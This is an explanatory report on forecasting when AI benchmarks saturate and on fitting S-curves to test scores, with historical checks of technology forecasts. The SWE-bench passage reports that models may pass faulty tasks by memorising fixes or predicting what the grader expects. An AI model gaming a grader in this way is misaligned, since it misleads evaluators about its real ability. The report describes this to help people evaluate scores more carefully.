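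Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals that stay between 0 and 100%. One is the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. For 95 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, a range equivalent to 15 months of progress in the worked example. The other comes from a beta distribution, obtained by assuming that all success rates are equally likely and then updating on the results. For 100 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 96.4% to almost 100%, so a perfect score sets a lower limit on ability but no useful upper limit.

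Several features of a test can make the error larger or smaller than the simple formula suggests:

- **Related questions.** Questions about the same passage of text tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of separate ones. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error.
- **Repeated answers.** Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. If difficulties are evenly spread, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half.
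- **Shared questions.** When two models take the same test, comparing them question by question removes some of the noise, because both tend to find the same questions hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a score of 50% on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers brings the error of a comparison down to 1 or 2 points.

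Which errors to include also depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone predicting the score on one particular test only needs to include the randomness in the models' answers, which repeated runs can reduce. They can ignore the error from the choice of questions, because the next model will face the same ones. Someone using the test as a sign of a wider ability has to include both kinds of error.

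### Fitting the counts instead of the logits

With more than two scores, a common shortcut is to convert each score to a logit and fit a least-squares line. This fails when a model scores 0 or 100%, because the logit is then infinite. Forecasters often clip such scores to a nearby value, such as 99.5% or 99.9% for a perfect score, but the value they choose can change the whole fit.

Suppose that two years after the second score in the worked example, a third model answers all 100 questions correctly. If the forecaster clips its score to 99.5%, the fitted slope is 2.29 a year. Clipping to 99.9% raises the slope to 2.86, and the line then puts the second model, which scored 50%, at 71%. *ProactBench* uses a less arbitrary formula, ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)) for k correct answers out of n, which stays finite at both ends. For a perfect score on 100 questions, it gives almost the same value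 as clipping to 99.5%, so the line still fits poorly.

Ordinary least squares gives every logit the same weight, even though a score of 95% has about five times the variance of a score of 50% on the logit scale. A perfect score gives even less information about the exact logit.

Binomial regression avoids both problems. It finds the curve that makes the observed numbers of right and wrong answers most likely, so it doesn't need the logit of any observed score. A model whose true success rate is 98% can score 100 out of 100. For the same three scores, binomial regression gives a slope of 1.87 and puts the second model at 56%, much closer to its actual 50%.

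Binomial regression assumes that answers are independent, so it understates uncertainty when they aren't. METR ran each model several times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. They used a beta-binomial model, which accounts for this correlation by letting the success rate vary from case to case. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, eight runs contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

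When a developer publishes a percentage without the number of questions, a forecaster can use beta regression instead. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution and estimates the overall scatter from the data. The distribution's spread shrinks near 0 and 100%. Beta regression can't take scores of exactly 0 or 100% without an adjustment, so it is better to use the counts of right and wrong answers when they are available.

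A forecaster can put an interval around a crossing date by simulating the test many times. In the worked example, each round draws new results for the two models, using success rates of 20% and 50%, refits the line and records when it reaches 90%. The middle 95% of those dates fall between about 0.9 and 3.2 years after the second score, with a central estimate of 1.6. The interval is lopsided because underestimating the slope delays the predicted date by more than overestimating it by the same amount brings the date forward. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the interval shrinks to between 1.3 and 1.9 years.

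Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, since individual models also score above or below the trend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) resampled whole models from their data 10,000 times and refitted their curves each time to get a distribution of dates for reaching 90% on two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of hacking exercises. This method captures the scatter between models, but not a change in the pace of progress after the data end or a curve of the wrong shape.

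### Which models to include

For a dangerous capability, the best model matters more than the average one. Krakauer therefore used only the running maximum, the highest score to date at each point. Pimpale and colleagues likewise picked out the frontier models, those that no earlier model had outscored.

This leaves very few points, and they are biased upwards. Suppose five models each have a true score of 50%, and each takes a 100-question test once. The highest of the five scores will be about 56% on average, through luck alone. In the worked example, that six-point gap equals two months of progress. The bias may also grow over time if more companies release models each year, which would make the trend look steeper than it is. Cheating or an accidental leak of the test questions also has a lasting effect, because a running maximum never comes down.

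Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted their curve to the 98th percentile of scores instead of the best score to reduce the influence of outliers. Their method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high by the same amount, so about 2% of models end up above it. This was possible because they had results for about 7,000 model versions. With only a dozen leading models, the 98th percentile would be practically the same as the best score.

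Including every model gives more data, but the curve then tracks the average model instead of the best ones. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so the average score can stall just because they start releasing more small models. Pimpale and colleagues combined the two approaches, using only frontier models to estimate how fast general ability rises and all models to estimate how ability translates into a test score. This assumes that ability translates into a score in the same way for strong and weak models.

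### Release date or computing power

The horizontal axis can be the release date or the computing power used to train the model. A curve against the release date gives a forecast date directly, but time is only a proxy for larger training runs and better methods, so the forecast fails if progress in either speeds up or slows down. If a company tests a model internally for three months before releasing it, the curve also puts the arrival of a dangerous capability three months late.

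Computing power is more directly connected to ability, and researchers usually plot its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase counts as one step. Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-curve of this kind, with an adjustable floor and ceiling, to openly available models. They then checked whether 98% of the next quarter's models fell below the curve, as intended. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that target. On a set of hard mathematics problems, too many of the newer models scored above the curve, because developers kept getting more out of the same computing power. Each check covered only about three months, so the stable results on four benchmarks are weak evidence for a forecast of several years.

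*Rosetta Stone*'s estimates suggest that this drift is general. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, and by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) with training compute held fixed. To get a date from training compute, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how fast training runs will grow and how fast methods will improve. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for their forecasts because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models.

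### Changes in elicitation

Scores can also rise over time because testers get better at drawing out what models can do. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best public setup for the same model scored 62.2%. The difference is 1.2 on the logit scale, which is equivalent to ten months of progress at the pace of the worked example.

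If the early scores in a series come from simple setups and the later ones from elaborate ones, the fitted slope includes the improvement in the setups. Pimpale and colleagues handled this by making two forecasts. One used only their own simple setup, which made the scores comparable but probably too low. The other added the best published scores, which were closer to what people could get from the models but came from different setups. The second kind of forecast is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, since attackers will use whatever setup works best.

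Smaller differences matter too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that the software that runs a test can shift a score by more than 5 points. In the worked example, going from 50% to 55% takes less than two months, but going from 90% to 95% takes six and a half. Forecasters should therefore use one setup for all scores if they can, and otherwise record which setup produced each score.

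### Whether the logit is the best transform

In June 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the logit with six other ways to stretch a bounded score. They wanted to use the scores developers had published to predict the ones they hadn't. Their data contained 2,604 known scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the rest and measured the error as a percentage of the true score. They tried every transform with each of twelve prediction methods.

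The method they eventually chose predicts a score from the model's overall level, the test's overall level and two further hidden factors. Its median error was 7.77% with the logit, 7.80% with the probit, 8.00% with each score replaced by its rank among the models on that test, and 8.25% with raw scores. Transforms that stretch only the bottom of the scale did worse than raw scores, with an error of 9.68% for the logarithm. In August, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the comparison with 4,905 scores, and the logit and the probit again had nearly equal errors.

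These results support using the logit or the probit, but the advantage over raw scores is small. With another method, predicting a model's scores from those of similar models, the gap shrank to less than a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison may understate the benefit for forecasting saturation, because the median error mostly reflects ordinary scores, and the transforms differ most near 0 and 100%. The comparison also involved filling in missing scores for existing models. Predicting the scores of future models is harder, since their abilities may lie outside the range of the data.

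*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly found that a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic did. Past scores may therefore give a forecaster little reason to prefer either curve, even though the two curves differ near saturation. In the worked example, the straight line reaches 100% after 1.7 years, when the logistic is still at 91%.

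## Estimating the ceiling

Without Fisher and Pry's assumption that the curve ends at 100%, the logistic curve becomes

f = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling. From early data, L is harder to estimate than the speed k or the midpoint t₀.

### Why early data don't show the ceiling

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly

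f ≈ L e^(−kt₀) e^(kt).

This is ordinary exponential growth. The data determine k and the product L e^(−kt₀) but not L and t₀ separately, which statisticians call an identification problem. A low ceiling with an early midpoint therefore produces nearly the same early scores as a high ceiling with a late one.

The two curves below both have a k of 1 per year. One has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its midpoint in year 5. The other has a ceiling of 40% and reaches its midpoint about eleven months earlier.

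| Year | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 19.2% |
| 6 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 39.2% |

In year 3 the curves are less than 2 points apart, which is smaller than the standard error of about 3 points for a score of 12% on 100 questions. The gap becomes noticeable in year 4, when the lower curve is already almost halfway to its ceiling.

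Only a slowdown in growth gives information about the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − f/L), so when the score f is at 5% of its ceiling L, growth has slowed by 5%. Random variation between models easily hides a change that small.

### How far off fitted ceilings are

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to artificial data, made from S-curves with known ceilings plus random errors, to measure how far off the fitted ceilings were. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95% and the number of fits as 40,000.

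Even under these good conditions, if the fitted ceiling is 80%, the true ceiling could be anywhere from about 65% to 100%. The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to know whether the data cover half of the curve. Using the fitted ceiling is risky, because if it is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do.

Fitted ceilings tend to be too low. Modis, who by 2007 had been fitting S-curves for 22 years, warns that all fitting programs have this bias and that noisy data make it worse. He recommends fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error. His method also relies on the forecaster's judgement of what is reasonable, so two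 people could get different ceilings from the same data.

Wagenvoort used simulated curves to measure the bias, in the same thesis as the 120 growth histories. Each curve had a k of 0.3 per year (a takeover time of about 15 years) and 50 yearly observations with random errors of 0.1 on the logit scale. Wagenvoort cut the curves off at various stages and ran 10,000 simulations for each stage, estimating the ceiling, speed and midpoint each time.

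When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, fits on the logit scale gave a median ceiling of 0.4 times the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The median estimate of the midpoint was 7 years after the last observation, compared with a true value of 10 years. A forecast based on these medians stayed close to the true curve up to about 20% of the true ceiling and then fell below it.

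Nonlinear least squares, which fits the shares directly instead of their logits, had a better median estimate, 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. In these simulations the largest shares also had the largest absolute errors, so the last few points dominated the fit. If those points were a little high, the estimated ceiling could become enormous, because raising an already high ceiling barely changes the early part of the curve. The average forecast was therefore far too high, even though the median forecast was too low.

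The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. It also appeared with Gompertz curves and with two other kinds of random error. Estimates of k were about right on average at every stage.

Underestimating the ceiling can make a dangerous capability threshold look unreachable. If a test's true ceiling is 100% and the best model scores 5%, a typical logit fit would put the ceiling at 40% under the conditions of Wagenvoort's simulation. A developer that planned to strengthen its safeguards at a score of 60% would wrongly conclude that models would never reach that score.

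### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort's correction relies on the fact that k and the size of the random errors are easier to estimate than the ceiling. It works as follows:

1. Fit an S-curve to the real data.
2. Use the estimated k and error size to simulate many curves with a known ceiling, cutting them off at different stages.
3. Fit each simulated curve in the same way, and calculate the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at each stage.
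4. Find the stage that best matches the real data, by comparing how far the last observation is from the estimated midpoint.
5. Divide the real data's estimated ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then refit k and t₀ with the new ceiling.

If the first fit gives a ceiling of 30% and the matching ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 75%. In simulations cut off at 5%, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates still ranged widely, from about 0.6 to 1.25 times its true value.

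The correction assumes that the data follow a single S-curve with no sudden change in trend, and that random errors are the same size all along the logit scale. If the error size varies, the simulations need the true ceiling as an input, which is the number the forecaster is trying to find. The estimates of k and the error size also become unreliable when observations are few or very noisy.

Wagenvoort tried the method on solar power and electric vehicles. The method projected about 9,000 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, compared with 6,700 in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. But the errors in the solar data were about five times as large as in the main simulations, and the vehicle data had only 15 observations. Wagenvoort presents both projections as illustrations of the method.

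AI test scores fit the assumptions badly. Their sampling error varies along the logit scale, and new training methods can change the pace of progress abruptly. A test may also saturate after only ten or so models have set records on it.

### What a percentage scale changes

No test score can exceed 100%, so a forecaster can fix the ceiling, L, at that value instead of estimating it from the curve. That leaves only k and t₀ to estimate. In Wagenvoort's analysis, estimates of both are about right on average if the ceiling is correct. A best score of 5% is therefore much more informative than 5,000 sales of a product whose eventual market is unknown.

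A model's ability can keep improving after its test score reaches 100%. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automated grader for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real software. They would have rejected many of them. A model that passed every task on the test could still have a lot to learn about writing usable code.

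Faulty questions can also put the practical ceiling below 100%. In principle, a forecaster can estimate the ceiling by counting the faulty questions and subtracting their share from 100%. SWE-bench Verified shows that this method can fail badly.

In the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026, the best score on the test rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82.

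In 49 of these tasks, the grading tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. If nobody could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, which implies a ceiling of 90–95%.

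Models soon passed both ceilings. In April, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. By September 1, *SWE-bench Verified*, published by the company Vals AI, listed independent test scores of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and at least 95% for six other models. At 97.0%, Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that the engineers had judged faulty.

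One explanation is that the answers were in the models' training data. The tasks come from public software projects, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the grading tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes during training.

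Memorisation may not explain everything. *Section 6*, a summary of the capability results in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says the pass rates stayed stable however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks that models might have memorised. OpenAI's engineers had also classed the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a better model may solve some of the difficult ones by guessing what the grader expects. Faults are often predictable, since a question with a typing error may still have an obvious intended answer, and a model that knows a common misconception can guess when the answer key contains it.

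The score limit implied by a count of faulty questions is therefore better treated as a warning level than as a ceiling. Models can score above it, but the extra points may reflect memory or skill at predicting the grader as much as the ability the test is meant to measure.

Some faults raise scores. After the first audit, OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new test's 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Subtracting those tasks would set the ceiling too low, near 70%, when models had already scored as high as 80.3%. Human reviewers found that in 9.4% of all the tasks, the main fault was lax grading tests, which inflate scores by letting incomplete fixes pass.

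Reviewers also disagree about how many questions are faulty. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* audits part of a very hard general test, and its 30% figure implies a ceiling of 70%. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, checked a similar set of questions and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%, which implies a ceiling of 82%. The fault rate is lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* cites an estimate of up to 5%. The Stanford researchers use unusual patterns in models' answers to decide which questions experts should check first. Up to 84% of the questions their method ranked as most suspicious were flawed, so it could greatly reduce the work of an audit.

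### Ceilings fitted to AI tests

Estimating the ceiling from the scores themselves has not worked well either. Krakauer fitted a ceiling of 94% for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using seven data points, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using eight. All the data points were from 2025 or earlier.

Models passed the fitted GPQA Diamond ceiling almost at once. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a score of 95.45% for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, two months before Krakauer's paper came out. By September 1, 17 models in its results had scored above 92%. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The fitted ceiling was therefore at least 4 points too low, even though the scores were already close to it. In the simulations, the bias disappeared long before scores got that close to the ceiling,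 but those fits used 50 observations instead of eight.

The MMLU ceiling is harder to check because testers have switched to other versions. Artificial Analysis lists a harder successor and a multilingual edition among its tests, but not the original.

An error of a few points in the ceiling can change a forecast a lot. In the worked example, the best score on a test rose from 20% to 50% in a year. If the ceiling is 92%, ln(p/(0.92 − p)) replaces the logit. This gives ln(20/72) = −1.281 for the first score and ln(50/42) = 0.174 for the second, so the slope is 1.455 a year. A score of 90% corresponds to ln(90/2) = 3.807, which the line reaches (3.807 − 0.174)/1.455 = 2.5 years after the second score, compared with 1.6 years for a ceiling of 100%. The table shows this time for four ceilings, in years after the second score.

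| Ceiling | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 96% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 92% | 1.2 | 2.5 | Never |
| 84% | 1.7 | Never | Never |

All four curves pass exactly through both scores, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as an audit of the questions. Audits can also be wrong, so it is safer to repeat the forecast with several ceilings than to pick one.

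The saturation date is less sensitive to the ceiling. If a test counts as saturated when the best score reaches 95% of its ceiling, saturation comes after 2.1 years with a ceiling of 100% and after 1.7 years with a ceiling of 84%. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly when a test will stop being useful without knowing the final scores.

The ceiling also affects how much progress a rise in the score represents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later. On the logit scale, this is a gain of 1.3 if the ceiling is 100%, but 2.7 if it is 95%. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the scores into the length of task each model could complete half the time, getting 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because,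 without a known saturation point, the results "could really be anything".

### The dispute over METR's time horizons

Task length has no upper limit, so anyone who fits an S-curve to it has to estimate the ceiling from the data. This caused a dispute in 2026 over METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR had found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had also fitted an S-curve, and reported that growth would not begin to level off until far in the future.

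Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They put the inflection point, when horizons grow fastest in hours, on June 6, 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so their fit implied that horizons would never exceed twice their mid-2025 level.

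The next model released after the analysis beat this curve's forecast, as shown in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In April 2026, a participant in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gave METR's most recent doubling time as 4.3 months, which meant growth had sped up instead of slowing as forecast.

The error arose partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR had used their logarithms. An error of 10 minutes counts the same in their fit whether the horizon is 5 minutes or 2 hours, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determined the curve. Nonlinear least squares was so erratic in Wagenvoort's simulations for the same reason. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because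 METR's curve was not designed to minimise that error and both figures come from the data used for fitting.

Their better argument is that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential. They treat a model's ability as the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, growth in the other keeps total ability rising quickly until it levels off too. If exponential growth has depended on a series of breakthroughs, extending the trend assumes that more will arrive in time, which past data can't show.

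This two-part model placed the inflection point for reasoning on June 6, 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. Models released early that year therefore count against the single S-curve but provide much less evidence about the two-part version. The shorter doubling time is evidence against both, though, because with a fixed set of components, the percentage growth rate should fall as each one levels off. It can rise only if a new component appears or an existing one speeds up. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps Ge and colleagues' claim and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

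*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that knowing a trend must end someday doesn't tell a forecaster when. Anyone who expects it to end soon should be able to name the cause, such as a limit on data centres or on better training methods. Without such a cause, the post recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + x) chance of lasting at least x more years. For AI progress since 2019, this gives a 50% chance of at least seven more years and a 22% chance of less than two.

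These figures depend on when the trend began. The post dates the first GPT model to 2017, and counting from that year lowers the 22% to 18%. The rule also assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend, so a forecaster who knows that a shortage of chips or electricity is approaching should give that knowledge more weight than the rule.

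## How often S-curve forecasts of technology came true

A forecasting method's hit rate is the share of its forecasts that come true. To calculate it, an analyst needs a tolerance for error and either forecasts recorded before the outcome was known or a backtest that hides the later data from the method. If a forecaster predicts a 40% market share and the product reaches 44%, the forecast is a hit with a tolerance of five points and a miss with a tolerance of two.

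The horizon also matters, because next year's share is easier to predict than the share in 2050. Finally, the method needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as a forecast of no change. If a product's share moves by less than five points in eight years out of ten, the no-change forecast has a hit rate of 80% at that tolerance, and a complicated method must score higher than that to be an improvement.

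Most published S-curves meet none of these conditions. Researchers usually fit the curve after the substitution has happened, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. Studying only completed substitutions exaggerates its accuracy further. Suppose 100 new technologies each win 5% of their market, after which 40 take over and 60 stall. A forecaster who predicted a full takeover every time would be wrong in 60 cases, but a historian who later plotted only the completed substitutions would see 40 smooth curves and none of the failures.

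### The energy forecasts

Cesare Marchetti and Nakicenovic tested their substitution model for several competing fuels by fitting it to world energy data from 1900 to 1920 only, then extending the lines by 50 years. The lines stayed close to the later data. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had held only 2% of the market in 1920. Marchetti (1992) cited this test in *Nuclear energy and its future* and suggested that market shares might be predictable 50 years ahead to within a few percent.

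The test on the years 1920 to 1970 was easier than a real forecast. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had data up to 1974 when they worked out the model's rules, so they already knew how those years had turned out. They were also lucky that no new fuel became important in that period, because the model can't predict new fuels.

Their projection from the 1970s to the end of the century was a real forecast. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared it with the outcome:

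| Fuel | Predicted share of world energy | Actual share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 12 too low |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 27 too high |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 15 too low |

All three errors are much larger than a few percent. The forecast also did worse than assuming no change. *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion*, an article by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, puts oil at 48% and coal at about 27% of total energy in 1973. Assuming the same shares at the end of the century gives an error of 11 points for oil and 2 for coal. Gas had at most the remaining 25%, so its no-change error was at most 25 points. The comparison is rough because the two sources may count total energy differently.

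The figure closest to the outcome may have been the 6% share that Marchetti and Nakicenovic gave nuclear power for 2000, which they assumed rather than derived from a fitted curve. Wagenvoort puts nuclear's share at about 4.5% from around 1995, but this is a share of useful energy, which excludes losses in conversion and delivery.

According to Devezas and colleagues, Smil's explanation is that many forces began to reshape the energy system after 1973, and the fuels' shares then largely stopped changing. He suggests several causes, including a worldwide revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency. He doubts that logistic curves suit long-range energy forecasts, because they can't account for changes within the system. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had thought such changes would hardly matter, since wars and price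 shocks had disturbed the trends in their data only briefly.

By 1992, Marchetti acknowledged that the shares of coal and gas had been flat since about 1975. He blamed laws that kept natural gas out of power plants. He expected gas use to surge and coal use to fall drastically during the 1990s as governments relaxed these laws, and he thought nuclear construction would probably restart on a grand scale.

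The predictions in this defence failed too. Coal still supplied about a quarter of the world's energy at the end of the century and nearly 29% in 2008, while nuclear's share levelled off. The defence also conflicts with Marchetti's main claim, because the same paper lists "whimsical regulations" among the disturbances that a trend later absorbs. If regulations can freeze market shares for 25 years, a forecaster has to predict the regulations as well.

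Devezas and colleagues tried to rescue the model by treating energy efficiency as another competitor. If efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.5 and a fuel holds 45% of the market, they assign 30% to the fuel and 15% to efficiency. The adjusted shares look more like a continuing substitution.

But this changes what was being forecast, and it doesn't fix the original numbers. World economic output per unit of energy rose by about 45% from 1970 to 2000. Dividing the actual shares by 1.45 lowers oil to 25.5%, almost exactly as predicted, and brings coal closer to its forecast, but it also lowers gas to 17%, which increases its error from 27 points to 35.

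Other energy forecasters also did badly. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2000, but the actual figure was 81.5 (Smil 2006, *Energy at the Crossroads*). The physicist Amory Lovins, an opponent of nuclear power, expected small-scale renewables to supply about ten times as much American energy in 2000 as new renewables actually did. According to Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting*, most American energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 were too high, and forecasters consistently underestimated the uncertainty. They did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

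### S-curves against a simple baseline

Judging how well a method works in general takes more than one famous failure. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) ran a broader test, using the number of papers posted each month to the preprint server arXiv in 148 subject categories. It treated each category as a technology and its paper count as a measure of progress.

With each method, they made two forecasts per category, one from the first third of the data and one from the first two thirds, for a total of 296. Each forecast covered the next three years. The baseline was a simple ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that here predicted each month's count from the previous month's count and forecast error.

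The median error was 36% for the S-curve and 38% for ARIMA, so the two methods were about equally accurate in a typical case. The mean error was 985% for the S-curve and 50% for ARIMA. A few very bad forecasts can create a gap this large between the mean and the median, since a single error of 10,000% adds 34 percentage points to the mean of 296 forecasts.

The worst errors came from emerging subjects whose growth hadn't started. An S-curve has to include a growth phase, and if the data are flat, the fitting program can place that phase just after the last observation without worsening the fit. The forecast then shows rapid growth that never happens.

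Glavackij and colleagues also give separate results for the early and late forecasts, on the smaller group of categories they had set aside to test a neural network:

| Forecast made from | S-curve, median error | ARIMA, median error | S-curve, mean error | ARIMA, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the data | 43% | 52% | 5,876% | 60% |
| First two thirds | 23% | 27% | 35% | 50% |

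Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over S-curves, and the early forecasts give good reason to prefer it. The S-curve's median error was lower in those forecasts, but its mean error was about a hundred times ARIMA's. In the late forecasts, the S-curve had both a lower median error and a lower mean error. The neural network, which was trained on many categories at once, had the lowest mean error overall, at 41.5%.

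These results apply only partly to test scores. Paper counts have no upper limit, so a false boom can produce an error of thousands of percent, while a forecast of a bounded score can't be off by more than 100 points. False booms are still possible on a test where every model scores near zero, because the early scores don't show when the rise will begin. The baseline was also easy to beat, because this version of ARIMA has no trend term.

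### Which methods and fields did better

Forecasts made at the time are harder to score than backtests because many are vague. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they covered shorter horizons.

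Fye et al. found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts had the most forecasts that eventually came true. Fitting a curve to past data means assuming that the trend will continue, so it can give a date without any evidence that the event will happen at all. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this is an average over many methods, and a particular method can still err mostly in one direction.

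In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002) reports in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

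Fye et al. likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing more predictable. Such trends might help forecast the computing power available for AI, but they are weaker evidence about what AI models will be able to do with that power.

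The 80% figure is also imprecise because the 100 forecasts covered nine fields, an average of about 11 each, and the panel had to judge whether loosely worded predictions had come true. Neither study gives a hit rate for S-curves, because Kahn and Wiener listed events instead of fitting curves, and Fye et al. grouped S-curves with other quantitative methods.

### 120 technologies forecast from early data

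Wagenvoort, François Lafond, J. Doyne Farmer and Joel Dyer tested S-curves directly on the 120 growth histories described earlier. They started with 1,362 data series and kept only distinct technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so that they knew the outcomes. A slightly asymmetric curve fit best, explaining 93% of the variation after the researchers rescaled every technology to the same speed, size and starting date. They fitted that curve in hindsight, and the errors in the backtest were much larger.

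They cut off each history when the technology had reached 5, 10, 25 or 50% of its final level, then forecast the rest. At the 5% cut, only 68 technologies had the five observations they required. Their Bayesian method combined the early data with prior assumptions about plausible ceilings, speeds and random errors to produce a range of outcomes with probabilities. They used the median as their single best forecast.

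The table converts their results into ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the typical forecast was either double or half the actual value.

| Forecast made at | Asymmetric curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of final level | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

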